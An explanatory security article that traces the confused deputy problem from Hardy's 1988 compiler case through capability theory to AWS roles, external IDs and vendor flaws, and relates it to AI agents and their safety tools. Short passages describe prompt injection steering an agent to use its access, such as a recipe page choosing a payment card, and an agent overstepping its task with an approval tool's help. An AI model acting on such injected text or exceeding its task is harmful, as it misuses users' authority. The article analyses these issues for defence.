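# How an AI agent's safety tools can become confused deputies

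## The compiler that overwrote a billing file: what a confused deputy is

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority for a requester who lacks that authority, because it cannot tell who it is acting for. Authority means what a person or program is able and permitted to do to a resource, such as a file, a database or a bank account. The requester only has to get a program that already has access to use that access on the wrong resource, without stealing a password or breaking into anything.

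The term "confused deputy" comes from a short 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, an operating-system designer, about a compiler that had wiped out a company's billing records. Researchers have since found the same fault in file-transfer servers, web browsers and cloud services. It now also occurs around AI agents, which are language models that work on a task by calling software tools in a loop. Companies that run agents use safety tools to inspect an agent's work, approve its actions or hold its passwords. Such a tool has authority that the agent lacks, and it acts on material that the agent gives it. Hardy's compiler had the same relationship to its users.

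### A licence meant for one file

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy calls his account "nearly true" and says he changed inessential details. The events took place around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler, a program that translates source code into code the machine can run, was in a system directory named SYSX. A customer who ran it could name a file for optional debugging output.

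Tymshare's staff wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so they had the compiler write counts to a statistics file, STAT, also in SYSX. To let the compiler write there, they gave it a "home files license". The operating system let any program with this license write files in its own home directory.

The company's billing file, BILL, was in SYSX too. A customer learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system to open the file for writing. Because the compiler had a home files licence, the operating system opened the file, and the debugging output replaced the billing data.

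Retellings usually simplify this. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) has the compiler keep the bills itself, which gives it a good reason to write to BILL. A footnote in the paper remarks that the change does not affect the point. That is true for the paper's purposes, but the simpler version hides something that Hardy's shows. His compiler had no reason to write to BILL, so a narrower licence, good for STAT alone, would have saved the billing data. It would not have removed the fault, because a customer could still have named STAT as the debugging file and ruined the statistics, and Hardy points out that STAT needs protecting as well. Giving a program less authority reduces the damage it can do, but the authority it keeps is just as easy to misdirect.

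### Why checking the name did not help

Hardy goes through the possible rules for checking a file name before the compiler uses it, and rejects each one.

If the compiler had refused every name outside the customer's own directory, it would have blocked customers who had good reasons to send output elsewhere. A rule against names in SYSX could have blocked legitimate output from people with access to that directory, and nobody had invented the name SYSX when the programmers wrote the output code. A rule against BILL alone would have left the other sensitive files in SYSX unprotected, and somebody would have had to revise the compiler every time a new one was added.

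Hardy is bothered most that the output code had been correct until the day the staff added the licence. To notice the problem, they would have had to examine every place in the compiler that wrote a file, and even then it would not have been clear what to change. The system's rules for opening files also kept growing. Each clause that allowed a new class of access created security holes in programs that had been secure, and each restriction broke programs that had been working. The last time Hardy wrote the rules down, they needed fourteen "ands" and "ors".

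Tymshare modified the system by adding a system call, a request that a program makes to the operating system. The call let a program "switch hats" by choosing whether to act on its own licence or on the authority of the person who had run it. This solved the compiler's problem. The compiler could use the customer's authority to open the debugging file, and the attempt would fail because the customer had no right to BILL. But some applications needed more than two hats, and programs also held kinds of authority that had nothing to do with files. Nobody saw an obvious way to generalise the call, and the changes spread through the system.

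The hat call at least points to the cause. On such a system, a program runs with the authority of whoever starts it, and the compiler also had its licence. It was supposed to use the licence for the statistics and the customer's authority for the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which one it was using. Miller and colleagues call this ambient authority, which applies to whatever a program does without the program selecting a permission. A file opens if any permission available to the program allows it.

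Hardy's second observation, which later work builds on, is that the compiler got the name of the file to write from the customer but got permission to write it from the licence. Specifying which thing is meant is called designation, and file names, account numbers and email addresses are all designators. At Tymshare anybody could designate BILL, and the system then searched for authority that would permit the write.

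His remedy is the capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and permits its use. (This security term is older than, and unrelated to, the usual sense in writing about AI, where a capability is something a model can do.) Whoever installs the compiler gives it a capability to STAT, and a customer who wants debugging output gives it a capability to the file that should receive that output. The compiler uses the first to write its statistics and the second to write the debugging output, so it doesn't have to interpret file names or consult permission rules. A customer who knows only the billing file's name has no capability to give it. *Object Capabilities*, a set of lecture slides by Heiser (2025), shows the same attempt on a modern compiler. The user tries to direct the output to the compiler's log, but the attempt to open the log fails because nobody on a capability system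 can name an object without having access to it.

Hardy had expected a system built this way to be overwhelmed by the number of capabilities. But he reports that his own system, KeyKOS, was smaller than comparable systems with access lists, because capabilities replaced so many separate mechanisms. He is much less keen on mixed systems, which added capabilities to the older mechanisms and sometimes had the drawbacks of both.

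### Access lists against capabilities

Unlike KeyKOS, most computers use access lists, which are kept with each resource and record who may do what to it. Textbooks often treat access lists and capabilities as two ways of storing one table, with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and the permitted kinds of access in the cells. Storing the table by column produces access lists, while storing it by row produces capabilities.

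Miller and colleagues call this equivalence a myth because the references in the two systems point in opposite directions. An access list is stored with the file and points to users, so a program needs some other way to say which file it wants. That requires a shared set of names, which anyone can use with or without access to the files. A capability is held by the program and points to the file, so it can both identify the file and grant access to it. In their terms, capability systems of the kind Hardy built have the property of "no designation without authority", which an access-list system cannot have.

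Requiring a program to select the authority it uses is a weaker property, but it also helps. The compiler could then keep one authority for the statistics and accept another from the customer. This generalizes the hat call. Separate authorities only help if the program keeps track of what each is for. A program that tries each one until something works is as exposed as the compiler was.

In practice, access lists are also coarse. They mostly name user accounts, and a program runs as whoever started it. The standard refinement is to give a program its own entry. Princeton University lecture slides on access control recommend this for an automatic grader, which has to read many students' private repositories but should not see everything that any one person can see. This is sensible, but it makes the grader a deputy, with access that none of the students who use it has. The VMS operating system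 went further and could attach an access list to a program that applied whenever the program ran. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Do capabilities work?* compares this to the home files privilege that caused the trouble on Tymshare's machine.

Tyler Close made the strongest claim against access control lists (ACLs) in *ACLs Don't*, a 2009 paper from HP Laboratories. He argues that the ACL model cannot produce correct access decisions once an interaction involves more than two principals, because the information needed for the decision is lost as a message passes from one party to the next. A principal is a person, program or organisation on whose behalf something is done and to whom permissions are granted.

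When a customer accesses a file directly, the list needs only the customer's identity. In the Tymshare case, the compiler acts between them, so the operating system receives a request from the compiler to write a file in SYSX. It should allow the request if the compiler is recording its own statistics, but refuse it if a customer chose the file. If the file is STAT, the two requests are identical in program, file and operation. Any rule that gives identical requests the same answer will therefore be wrong in one of the cases. The problem is worst where the parties have no reason to trust one another, since nobody can then assume that the customer chose the file innocently.

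Web browsers have the same problem. When a browser sends a request to a website, it attaches the user's cookies, the small tokens that keep a person logged in, whether the user clicked a button or another page they were visiting caused the request. Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!*, an essay on attacks that trick people into clicking hidden buttons, compares the browser to Hardy's compiler because the browser acts both for the user and for the sites whose pages it displays, and the site receiving a request cannot tell which of them caused it.

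A careful access-list system can get this right to some extent. The hat call did so for the compiler. Websites do it by placing an unguessable secret in their own forms and rejecting any submission that lacks it, which Waterken describes as the most popular defence against forged requests. Cloud providers have a similar measure, the external ID, which tells a service's customers apart. Each measure puts back into the request some of the information that Close says gets lost.

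Another common proposal is for the deputy to check whether the requester could have reached the target directly. Alan Karp, a computer scientist, objects in *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (2026), a mailing-list thread that Miller started, that in many settings letting the deputy learn what the requester may see would breach policy or even medical privacy law. The proposal also has trouble with STAT, the compiler's statistics file. An access list could record that a request comes from "the compiler, run by this customer", and some designs do keep such compound identities. But the compiler also writes its statistics during that customer's run, and Karp notes that the code updating the log acts for the compiler, not for the person who started it. The full chain of callers therefore doesn't show which of them chose the file.

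Close is therefore right about a list that covers only the caller, the target and the requested operation. A system that adds the missing information can decide correctly, but it is then using something very like a capability, and it relies on every programmer remembering to use it every time.

In December 2009, people on a mailing list of the W3C, the body that sets web standards, argued at length about whether that is a practical objection. Miller (2009) asked what more anyone needed before calling the science settled, if access lists had undisputed weaknesses and the supposed weaknesses of capabilities had all been refuted. Stachowiak (2009), writing from Apple, replied that a formal difference might not outweigh everything else in a given case. The web already ran on cookies, nobody had a workable alternative for keeping users logged in, and even the protocol that Close and Miller were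 proposing depended on cookies at some point. He preferred to reduce the risks of the existing model, which is mostly what the web has done since.

Others doubted that capabilities suit the rules people want to express. Gutmann (2015), in *Do capabilities work?*, argues that users want rules such as "nobody outside payroll sees pay details", and that access lists state these better. In a related thread, named after the 2003 paper *Capability Myths Demolished*, a critic accuses the paper of picking examples on which capabilities do well. Both complaints have some force. An access list shows at a glance who can see a file, which auditors ask all the time. But neither complaint shows how an access list would have protected the billing data.

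### What capabilities do not prevent

The capability side had a blind spot too. In 2016 Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, gave what they believe to be the first formal definition of a program that is free of the problem. They model a program as a series of commands, each running with the authority of some principal, with a gap into which an attacker can put any code that the attacker's own authority allows. Take every protected location *r* that the attacker would like to change. The program is free of confused deputies if, for each such *r*, at least one of these holds:

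1. The final value of *r* is the same whatever code the attacker runs.
2. The attacker could have written that final value to *r* directly.

In the first case the attacker can't influence *r*, and in the second the attacker doesn't need a deputy. In the compiler example, plain access control fails this test, but capabilities pass it because the attacker can never get a reference to the billing file to hand over.

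Capabilities do not stop every confused deputy attack. Suppose a privileged program already holds a capability to *r*, and its job is to copy into *r* whatever it finds in a place the attacker can write. The attacker designates nothing but controls what ends up in *r*. Rajani and colleagues liken this to an attack on a database through a web server. Or suppose the program writes one of two fixed values to *r*, depending on a yes-or-no flag that the attacker can set. The attacker supplies neither the target nor the values but still decides which value is written. Rajani and colleagues call such cases implicit designation. They also prove that capabilities stop every attack if privileged code never holds a reference to anything the attacker cares about, but concede that this restriction makes the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

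Provenance, a reliable record of where an instruction or a value came from, does stop every attack in their model. Their full version labels each value with the least trusted source that could have influenced it, through copying or through a branch in the program, and uses these labels to block writes to protected locations. This slows programs down and halts some harmless ones. Some outside influence is also legitimate, since a customer who submits a longer program should get a larger bill, so programmers need a way to declare that a piece of code acts on outside input on purpose.

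A capability system can also recreate the original fault in a cruder way, if the deputy puts its own capabilities in a table and lets the client choose one by name. The client again names the resource while the deputy supplies the authority to use it. When Karp asked a mailing list, in *Confused deputy* (2026), whether anyone had proved that a capability system could not recreate the fault, the first reply gave this example and said it was easy to do.

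### The condition in symbols

For AI agents, Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the condition in terms of a set *R* of permissions, where (*a*, *b*) ∈ *R* means that *a* may access *b*. An agent is a confused deputy when it accesses a target and

(user, target) ∉ *R*, while (agent, target) ∈ *R*,

where the user is the authenticated person who started the task. The user may not reach the target, the agent may, and the agent reaches it for the user.

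If the compiler is the agent and BILL is the target, the condition holds, as it should. But both formulas also hold when the target is STAT. The customer may not write STAT, the compiler may, and the compiler does write it during a task that the customer started, which is exactly what Tymshare wanted. Only the words "for the user" at the end of the condition distinguish this legitimate write from the attack, and *R* does not record whom a write is for. Miller complained more generally in the thread *Testing for a confused deputy vulnerability* (2019) that most formal treatments of access control cannot even express the problem, and he knew of no automated tool that looks for it.

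Karp's working definition doesn't mention the requester's permissions: "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else." It is easy to remember and emphasizes designation, as Hardy did. It is also broad, since it includes a deputy serving someone who was entitled to the resource anyway.

### Agents and the tools around them

At each step, an agent's model receives the user's request, the record of what it has done and seen so far, and any stored memory, then produces its next action. The action is usually a tool call, a structured request to run an operation with given values, such as searching a set of recipes or sending a message to a given address. The result goes into the record, and the next step begins.

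Agents are unusually easy to confuse because everything reaches the model as text in one stream. The compiler at least received the customer's file name in a separate field, but an agent that reads a web page gets the page's words alongside its user's. Prompt injection is text that an agent reads in a web page or other material and treats as an instruction. Siu and colleagues point out that users often want an agent to follow outside text, as when a recipe gives an oven temperature. They count it as an attack only when the instruction comes from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task.

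One of their own examples exposes a weakness in that definition. A user asks an agent to order ingredients for dinner, and the recipe page contains a line telling it which of the user's payment cards to use. Paying for the food serves the task, but they still call this a violation because only the user should choose the card. They are right, because an outsider chose the resource and the agent supplied the authority to use it, as with the compiler's debugging file. Their formal test for a secure action, however, allows an action prompted by an outside instruction whenever the action serves the task. The test separately requires every action to serve the task, so the clause about where instructions come from can never reject anything by itself. The test is therefore too weak, and it would allow the payment unless a different rule, on data flows, caught it.

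The safety tools come in a few kinds. A monitor is a program or model that inspects an agent's work and can flag, block, repair or release it. An approval system is a person or program that decides whether a proposed action can go ahead. A secret manager stores credentials, such as passwords and access keys, and gives them out according to rules. A credential broker uses credentials on the agent's behalf, so the agent never holds them. Some systems also check whether each tool call is permitted before it runs.

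All of these can suffer from a check-to-use gap, the interval in which the thing that was checked can change before it is used. A related mismatch can occur without any delay. In *String processing errors*, Karp (2026) relays a warning that security checks usually look at the text of a name, while execution acts on whatever the system takes the name to mean. If the system interprets the name differently from the check, it acts on something the check did not approve.

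Most repairs rely on provenance or on binding, which ties a permission to one requester, target, purpose or set of values so that it doesn't work for any other. Hardy's capability binds a permission to a target. Attenuation lets each program pass a permission on in the same or a narrower form, but not broaden it.

Such a system can have a confused deputy in two ways. In the first, an outsider steers the agent. Someone who cannot read a company's files sends an email that gets the company's agent to fetch them using its own access. The outsider is the requester and the agent is the deputy. In the second, there is no outsider. The agent is the requester, and the deputy is a safety tool that serves it too freely. Siu and colleagues describe an agent that goes out to buy ingredients and also puts a new frying pan in the basket because the recipe recommends one. The agent has stretched its task,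 and if an approval system or a secret manager then helps it, that tool has used its authority for a requester that had none for that purpose.

The two can also occur together. An outsider steers the agent into requesting a key from the secret manager, which receives the request from an agent it recognizes. This is Close's three-party problem with one more party.

People who study the subject disagree about what counts as a confused deputy. The thread *Is this a confused deputy?* (2025) discusses a case in which Alice asks Bob which file to write, and Bob, who has no permission to write it himself, gives her a harmful answer. One participant calls Bob a malicious trustee and says Alice is not a confused deputy, because by taking his orders she has in effect given him full control. Another stresses that she asked for the instructions, so she had the chance and the duty to check them. An agent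 that reads a web page because its user told it to is in something like Alice's position, and whether it is called a confused deputy matters less than the missing check.

Four questions identify that check in any particular case: who asked, whose authority the program used, what named the target, and what should have tied these together. In an example from Siu and colleagues, an employee asks a company's agent to show everyone's salaries, and the agent, which has access to the personnel database for administrative work, runs the query. The employee made the request and named the target in it, but the agent used its own authority. Nothing tied the query to what that employee was allowed to see. Siu and colleagues say the agent should have run it with the employee's permissions instead of its own.

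## Cloud roles, the external ID and security scanners

Companies that run their systems on Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud-computing platform, often hire vendors to collect logs or scan for insecure settings. Each vendor needs access to the customer's account, and most serve all their customers from one shared system. That system has to keep a separate source of authority for each customer, compared with two for Hardy's compiler, and enter the right account whenever someone logs in and asks for a report.

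### Letting a vendor in

A customer can create a user for the vendor and hand over that user's access key, a pair of values that works like a name and password for programs. AWS advises against this. A key works until somebody withdraws it, and AWS's *SEC03-BP09 Share resources securely with a third party* (2023) warns that it works for anyone who has it. AWS recommends that customers instead create a role, which is a set of permissions in the customer's account that somebody else can take on for a limited time.

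Every role has two policies. The permission policy lists what a user of the role may do, such as read billing data. The trust policy lists who may take on, or "assume", the role, and for a vendor it contains the vendor's AWS account number. When the vendor asks to assume the role, AWS checks the requesting account against the trust policy. If they match, AWS returns temporary credentials that expire within twelve hours.

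The vendor also has to specify which role it wants, using the role's Amazon Resource Name (ARN), which contains the customer's account number and the role's name. The customer supplies the ARN when signing up. The ARN is a designator and gives no access by itself, because AWS rejects requests from any account that the trust policy doesn't list.

AWS does not treat the ARN as a secret, and it can be easy to find or guess. *AWS IAM Assume Role Vulnerabilities Found in Many Top Vendors*, a 2020 post by the security-testing company Praetorian, describes account numbers and role names appearing in documentation, published code, screenshots and slides. Vendors also tend to suggest the same role name to every customer, and most customers keep it, so the ARNs that two customers give the same vendor may differ only in the account number.

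### Two customers of one vendor

AWS's *The confused deputy problem* uses the example of Example Corp, a company that monitors its customers' AWS accounts to reduce their costs. It knows one customer as 12345 and another as 67890. Without an external ID, this can happen:

1. Customer 12345 creates a role whose trust policy admits Example Corp's account, and gives Example Corp the ARN.
2. Example Corp assumes the role and reports on 12345's spending, as agreed.
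3. Customer 67890 signs up and, when Example Corp asks for a role, supplies the ARN of 12345's role, which it has learned or guessed.
4. Example Corp assumes that role on behalf of 67890, and 67890 gains access to 12345's resources through Example Corp's service.

AWS applied its rules correctly at every step. The trust policy allows Example Corp to assume the role, and the requests in steps 2 and 4 come from the same caller and are for the same role. Tyler Close described this loss of information.

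AWS's remedy, the external ID, is an extra field in the request to assume a role. Example Corp gives each customer a unique value. The customer assigned 12345 adds a condition to its role's trust policy requiring the field to contain that value. Real values are usually long random strings. Whenever Example Corp assumes a role, it fills in the value of the customer it is working for.

| Customer asking Example Corp | Caller | Role requested | External ID sent | Result |
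|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12345 | Example Corp | 12345's role | 12345 | AWS allows it |
| 67890 | Example Corp | 12345's role | 67890 | AWS refuses it |

*How to Use External ID When Granting Access to Your AWS Resources*, an article by Bean on AWS's security blog, describes the field as the vendor's declaration of whom it is acting for. The role's owner uses the condition to require that the vendor be acting for the owner. But AWS only compares two strings and can't tell whether the declaration is true, so the protection depends on how the vendor fills in the field.

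### Why the vendor has to choose the value

Suppose Example Corp's sign-up page asked customers for both the ARN and the external ID. Customer 67890 could enter 12345's details for both, Example Corp would pass them on, and the request would match the trust policy. Dileepan and McDowell give this as the reason for vendors to generate the external ID themselves in *Securely Using External ID for Accessing AWS Accounts Owned by Others*. They add that vendors must stop customers from changing it later, since that has the same effect.

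Two honest customers could also pick the same value by accident, and each could then reach the other's account through the vendor. Bean points out that only the vendor can guarantee that every value is unique.

The customer must be able to specify the target role, because the vendor can't know which role the customer has created. But the vendor must not let the customer specify who is making the request, and has to take that from its own record of who is logged in.

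The external ID protects customers only if they add a condition to the role's trust policy requiring it. A role without that condition accepts every request from the vendor, whatever the external ID field contains. AWS therefore asks vendors to try each new role without the external ID and to reject the role if the attempt succeeds. Datadog Security Labs' *A SaaS provider's guide to securely integrating with customers' AWS accounts* (2024) suggests repeating the test on a schedule, because a customer can remove the condition later.

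AWS recommends a different external ID for each AWS account, but a large customer with fifty accounts finds this tedious and would rather use the same one everywhere. Praetorian names this as one of the main reasons vendors let customers edit the value. Sharing an ID leaves the company's own accounts less isolated from each other. Someone who learned the ID from a poorly guarded test account could use a vendor's badly built service to get into the account with the company's most sensitive data.

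An external ID ties the role to a customer of the vendor, but it doesn't distinguish between that customer's employees or between the purposes for which the vendor uses the role. Evans, in *Cloud Vendor Integrations Gone Wrong*, notes that the check gives no protection once an attacker has taken over the customer's login at the vendor, or the vendor's whole platform. The role's permission policy then limits the damage. A vendor can reduce it further by requesting temporary credentials with narrower permissions than the role allows, which is called attenuation. Datadog Security Labs recommend this for vendors whose software has separate parts, so that, for example, the part that analyses costs never holds permission to change a server.

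### When the deputy is one of AWS's own services

CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, records who did what in an account. A company with many accounts usually collects these logs in one bucket in S3, AWS's file-storage service. The bucket has its own access list, called a bucket policy, and the owner adds an entry that lets CloudTrail write logs to the bucket.

That entry covers the service as a whole, and every AWS customer uses the same service. A stranger who knows the bucket's name can set up CloudTrail in another account and configure it to deliver logs to the bucket. The delivery comes from CloudTrail, so the bucket policy allows it. AWS explains that the policy authorises the service, not the person who configured it. This is very close to what happened at Tymshare.

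AWS's repair is for its services to attach a note to their requests, recording whom they are acting for. The bucket's owner can then add a condition on that note, at one of four levels:

- `aws:SourceArn` admits the service only when it acts for one particular resource, such as one CloudTrail configuration, or "trail".
- `aws:SourceAccount` admits it when it acts for one account.
- `aws:SourceOrgID` admits it when it acts for any account in one organisation.
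- `aws:SourceOrgPaths` admits it when it acts for accounts in one branch of an organisation.

AWS's CloudTrail guidance, *Cross-service confused deputy prevention*, calls the first of these conditions the most effective, provided the owner gives the full ARN. The broader conditions are easier to maintain, but one that checks only the organisation lets any team's trail write to any other team's bucket.

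AWS fills in the field for bucket owners, so unlike a vendor's customers, they don't depend on an outside company to do it, but they still have to write the condition. A company can write it once for all its accounts with a resource control policy, a central rule that overrides the policies on individual resources. AWS's example policy stops its services from accessing any of a company's buckets unless they are acting for that company's organisation. The rule skips requests that carry no source account, because some services work without one and a stricter rule would break them, so those requests need some other protection.

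AWS itself left the conditions out at first. In November 2020, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, went through the AWS services that accept access from other accounts and found three with this fault in ten days. Wiz's *Black Hat 2021* (2021) describes them. With CloudTrail and with Config, which records an account's settings, the policy AWS created automatically let anybody have logs written to a customer's bucket. The third, Serverless Repository, was worse because it let outsiders read files from customers' private buckets.

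AWS quickly added conditions to the policies it generated, but customers owned the policies already in use, so AWS could only warn them. Five months later, Wiz found the old policy on over 90% of the Serverless Repository buckets it surveyed. Over 25% of environments still had the old CloudTrail policy. Wiz cautions that its single sample may not represent AWS customers in general.

AWS handled a later case differently. Datadog Security Labs' *Amplified exposure* (2024) describes how people in other accounts could take over roles belonging to Amplify, AWS's service for building apps. On 28 February 2024 AWS began blocking other accounts from assuming these roles, and a day later it stopped anyone from creating new roles with the same weakness. A second variant stayed open until 8 April. Fixes like these also protect customers who never read their warnings.

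New policies can still be wrong, depending on which tool a customer uses to create them. Include Security's *The AWS Console and Terraform Security Gap* (2026) looks at permissions that let API Gateway, which receives web requests, run a customer's function. AWS's web console requires the customer to name the source gateway. The source is optional in AWS's programming interface, its command-line tool and Terraform, a popular program for setting up cloud systems from written configuration. If the customer leaves it out, any gateway in the same region, including a stranger's, can run the function. Wiz found the same check missing in 2020, and companies that automate their setup use the tools that don't require it.

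### Ninety vendors tested

Praetorian tested whether 90 vendors handled the external ID properly. The vendors ranged from new startups to billion-dollar companies, and most sold cloud security. The tester signed up as a customer and looked for a way to choose or change the ID.

At 37% of the vendors, the fault was in the web pages that customers used. Some of these vendors hadn't understood what the external ID was for. Others had locked the value on the sign-up form but left it editable on the form for later changes. At another 15%, customers couldn't edit the value on the page, but the vendor's server accepted a different one when the tester sent it. In total, 52% of the vendors had one of these two faults.

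Being able to change the external ID does not prove that one customer can reach another's account. Whenever the tester managed to change it, they opened a second account with the same vendor to check for other barriers. This second attempt was often blocked because many vendors refuse an AWS account number that another customer has already registered. Praetorian excluded vendors that accepted only access keys, so the percentages describe vendors that offered roles.

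The sample wasn't random. Praetorian came across many of the vendors while working for its own clients, and it withheld their names to give them time to fix the faults, so nobody can repeat the test on the same companies. The percentages also combine faults of very different severity. Praetorian would rate a vendor that could read only billing data and settings as a low or medium risk, and one that could read or write stored files as probably critical. Most of the sampled vendors sold security, and many had paid for penetration tests for years, so a general ignorance of security is unlikely to explain the faults.

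This fault is particularly serious in security scanners. A scanner produces a sorted list of the weaknesses in a customer's account, so anyone who gets it to scan somebody else's account receives that list. Products that fix the weaknesses they find also need permission to make changes, sometimes as administrators.

Refusing account numbers that are already registered does not protect former customers who leave the role in place. Customers who try a product and drop it often remove the account from the vendor's site but forget the role, which the vendor cannot delete. Somebody else can then register the number, and the role still works. One of Evans's four rules for customers is to delete the role when the contract ends.

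Praetorian's *Alibaba Cloud Cross Account Trust* reports that Alibaba Cloud's roles had no external ID when Praetorian examined them, and that Alibaba had announced no plans to add one. Each vendor therefore had to keep its own list of which account belonged to which customer. This workaround also blocked some legitimate uses, such as connecting two groups of servers that share an account.

### Microsoft Defender for Cloud

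Microsoft's Defender for Cloud scans for insecure cloud settings, including those in customers' AWS accounts. On 7 February 2024 Brandon Evans and Eric Johnson, who teach cloud security at the SANS Institute, reported a confused deputy problem in the scanner. Evans described the flaw as very similar to AWS's Example Corp scenario, except that it crossed from one provider's cloud into another's. A month later Microsoft's security response centre rated it critical, and the two received a bounty.

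*Unauthorized Access to AWS Account Findings in Microsoft Defender for Cloud* (BrandonE, 2024), a vulnerability-database entry, attributes the exposure to a flawed setup template that Microsoft had published in a public code repository. Customers who used the template created resources in their AWS accounts that gave Defender access, and under limited circumstances Defender's findings about those accounts could reach unauthorised third parties. The entry describes such deployments as rare and dates the exposure to before 7 March 2024.

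The "critical" flaw in Defender therefore affected a small group of customers. *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, a later SANS article by Hartman, keeps the phrase "under certain conditions" but doesn't mention the template, so a reader could easily conclude that every Defender customer was exposed. The public accounts support the narrower claim that a small group was. If Evans's comparison with Example Corp holds, Defender used one customer's access and gave the results to somebody else, because nothing tied that access to the customer who had granted it.

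Defender couldn't have just used an external ID. It enters AWS through federation, in which Microsoft's identity service signs a token and AWS exchanges it for temporary credentials, and external IDs don't work with that exchange. Evans recommends putting a condition on something else the vendor controls, such as the name it gives each session. To demonstrate this, he built a deliberately insecure scanner that lets any user scan the account of a customer called Alice, but names each session after the logged-in user. Alice can block other users herself by changing her role to admit only sessions with her name. This works because users can't choose the session name, just as they must not be able to choose the external ID.

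According to Microsoft's *Authentication architecture for AWS connectors*, AWS currently checks that the token is for the expected application, that Microsoft signed it, and that the signer's certificate matches. These checks would give the same result for every Defender customer, because one application run by Microsoft serves them all. Further conditions on the role restrict which identities can use it. Microsoft says these keep out other Microsoft identities, but doesn't explain how they distinguish one Defender customer from another. That distinction has to be made in those conditions or inside Defender itself.

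### AppSync: a check that failed

AppSync is an AWS service that lets developers build an interface to their databases. The developer creates a role with access to the database, writes a trust policy that admits AppSync, and tells AppSync which role to use. Since the trust policy admits the whole service, it doesn't stop developers in other accounts from naming the same role. AppSync therefore checked the account number in the role's ARN and refused any role from outside the developer's own account.

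Datadog Security Labs' *A confused deputy vulnerability in AWS AppSync* (2022) reports a way around AppSync's check on roles. AWS (2022) attributes the flaw to a "case-sensitivity parsing issue". The code that checked a request and the code that carried it out handled capitalization differently, so AppSync could use a role that the check had not examined. A stranger could then have reached whatever that role gave access to. This case fits Alan Karp's warning about names that a check reads one way and the system reads another.

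The typical trust policy shown by Datadog Security Labs has no source condition, so once a request had passed AppSync's check, nothing else checked whom AppSync was acting for. If the policy had included a source condition and AppSync had reported the source accurately, AWS would have checked the source again when the role was used.

Datadog Security Labs reported the flaw on 1 September 2022. AWS reproduced it the next day and had a fix in place by 6 September, and both companies published on 21 November. AWS searched its logs back to the launch of the service and concluded that only the researchers had exploited the flaw, working between their own accounts. Customers would have struggled to confirm this themselves, because their logs list AppSync as the caller, just as in normal use. The real requester's identity was missing from those logs as well as from the decision to allow access.

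Expert Insights' *Microsoft Researcher Reveals How Three Chained Azure Flaws Enabled Cross-Tenant Identity Takeover* describes another mismatch over letter case, this time in Microsoft's cloud, Azure. A request skipped the strict check, but the software behind it still handled the request as normal. This left other customers' identity tokens within reach until Microsoft fixed the mismatch.

### Is the external ID a secret?

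AWS says the external ID is "not intended to be a 'secret'" and could be a customer account number. Anyone with permission to view a role can see its external ID, and CloudTrail records the value in plain text. But AWS's guidance is not entirely consistent, because it also describes the ID as known only to the customer and the vendor, and advises against using anything that can be guessed.

Praetorian wants vendors to treat the external ID like a private key, keeping it out of their logs and no longer displaying it once the connection works. It also wants AWS to stop logging the ID in plain text. Datadog Security Labs agrees with AWS that the ID is not a secret, but still recommends using a random value.

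Files.com, a file-transfer company, derives each external ID from the customer's public web address. Its *STS Role Assumption Security* tells security teams that have complained about this that an outsider who knows the address can't use it, because only Files.com's own account can assume the role. That is a good answer about outsiders, but the external ID exists to protect against the vendor's other customers. They don't need to get into Files.com's account, because Files.com makes the request for them. Files.com keeps them out only if it always sends the ID of the customer who is actually asking.

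When a vendor assigns each customer's external ID, AWS is right that keeping it secret adds nothing. Customer 67890 can know that another customer's ID is 12345 but has no way to make Example Corp send it. When a vendor lets customers supply the ID, its secrecy is the last obstacle to an attack. Praetorian found some form of this flaw at about half the vendors it tested, which is a decent reason to make the ID long and random. It is a weaker reason to handle the ID like a key, because a vendor careful enough to do that could fix the form that accepts the ID instead, and the customer's own staff can read the ID in the role anyway.

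### Roles or keys

AWS recommends roles over access keys because keys can be stolen. Datadog Security Labs considers leaked access keys the most common cause of security incidents on AWS. With roles, the vendor stores no customer keys, and any credentials that leak expire within hours.

Praetorian doubts that this settles it. If a vendor handles external IDs badly, the ARN and the external ID together function as a key, but nobody rotates or guards them like one. Praetorian also suspects that roles make it easier for a vendor to stay quiet after a break-in. A vendor whose keys are stolen has to ask every customer to replace them, whereas one whose role was misused can point out that the credentials expired after an hour, even though an intruder could have kept renewing them. Praetorian prefers a combination, in which the customer gives the vendor a key that can only be used to assume a role,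 and only from the vendor's network.

Keys have another advantage, which follows from Hardy's argument. A key both selects an account and opens it, much as a capability does. Customer 67890 can't give Example Corp the key to 12345's account without having it, and a customer who had it could open the account without Example Corp. An ARN only selects the account, which is why roles need the external ID and keys don't. But anyone who obtains a key can copy it and use it from anywhere, so theft is generally much more damaging with keys than with roles.

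Roles still seem the better choice for most vendors, because a vendor can fix the confused deputy problem for all its customers by writing its software carefully, but it can't stop keys from leaking outside its own systems. Praetorian noted in 2020 that Google and Microsoft both relied on keys for this kind of access, but Evans reports that all three large providers now support temporary credentials between clouds. Meanwhile, Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found that the share of AWS users with access keys more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026.

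### How common missing conditions are now

The most direct recent figure comes from Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024), which covers thousands of Datadog's customers. It found that 2% of the roles that admit known vendors did not require an external ID. Each organisation had 10.2 vendor roles on average, so there was about one unprotected role for every five organisations. Excessive permissions were more common, as one vendor role in ten let the vendor read all the data in the account or take the account over completely.

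Datadog's 2% and Praetorian's earlier 52% measure different things, so they don't show a decline. Datadog counted customers' roles that lack the external ID condition, while Praetorian counted vendors that let customers tamper with the ID. A role that requires an external ID passes Datadog's test even if the vendor that uses it lets anybody type one in. Nobody seems to have repeated Praetorian's test on a similar scale, so the number of vendors that still have the fault is unknown.

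Datadog's November 2026 edition has no figure for external IDs, but it reports that 55% of organisations had a "data perimeter" somewhere, up from 40% in 2025. Data perimeters are policies that restrict access to trusted accounts or networks. The figure is only a rough guide to the use of source conditions, because Datadog counts any of fifteen conditions, several of which concern networks, and leaves out `aws:SourceArn`, the one AWS recommends most for CloudTrail. Most of these organisations put their conditions on individual buckets, so somebody has to remember to add them to each one. Only 0.4%, up from 0.1% the year before, used resource control policies, which can apply a source condition to every bucket in every account at once.

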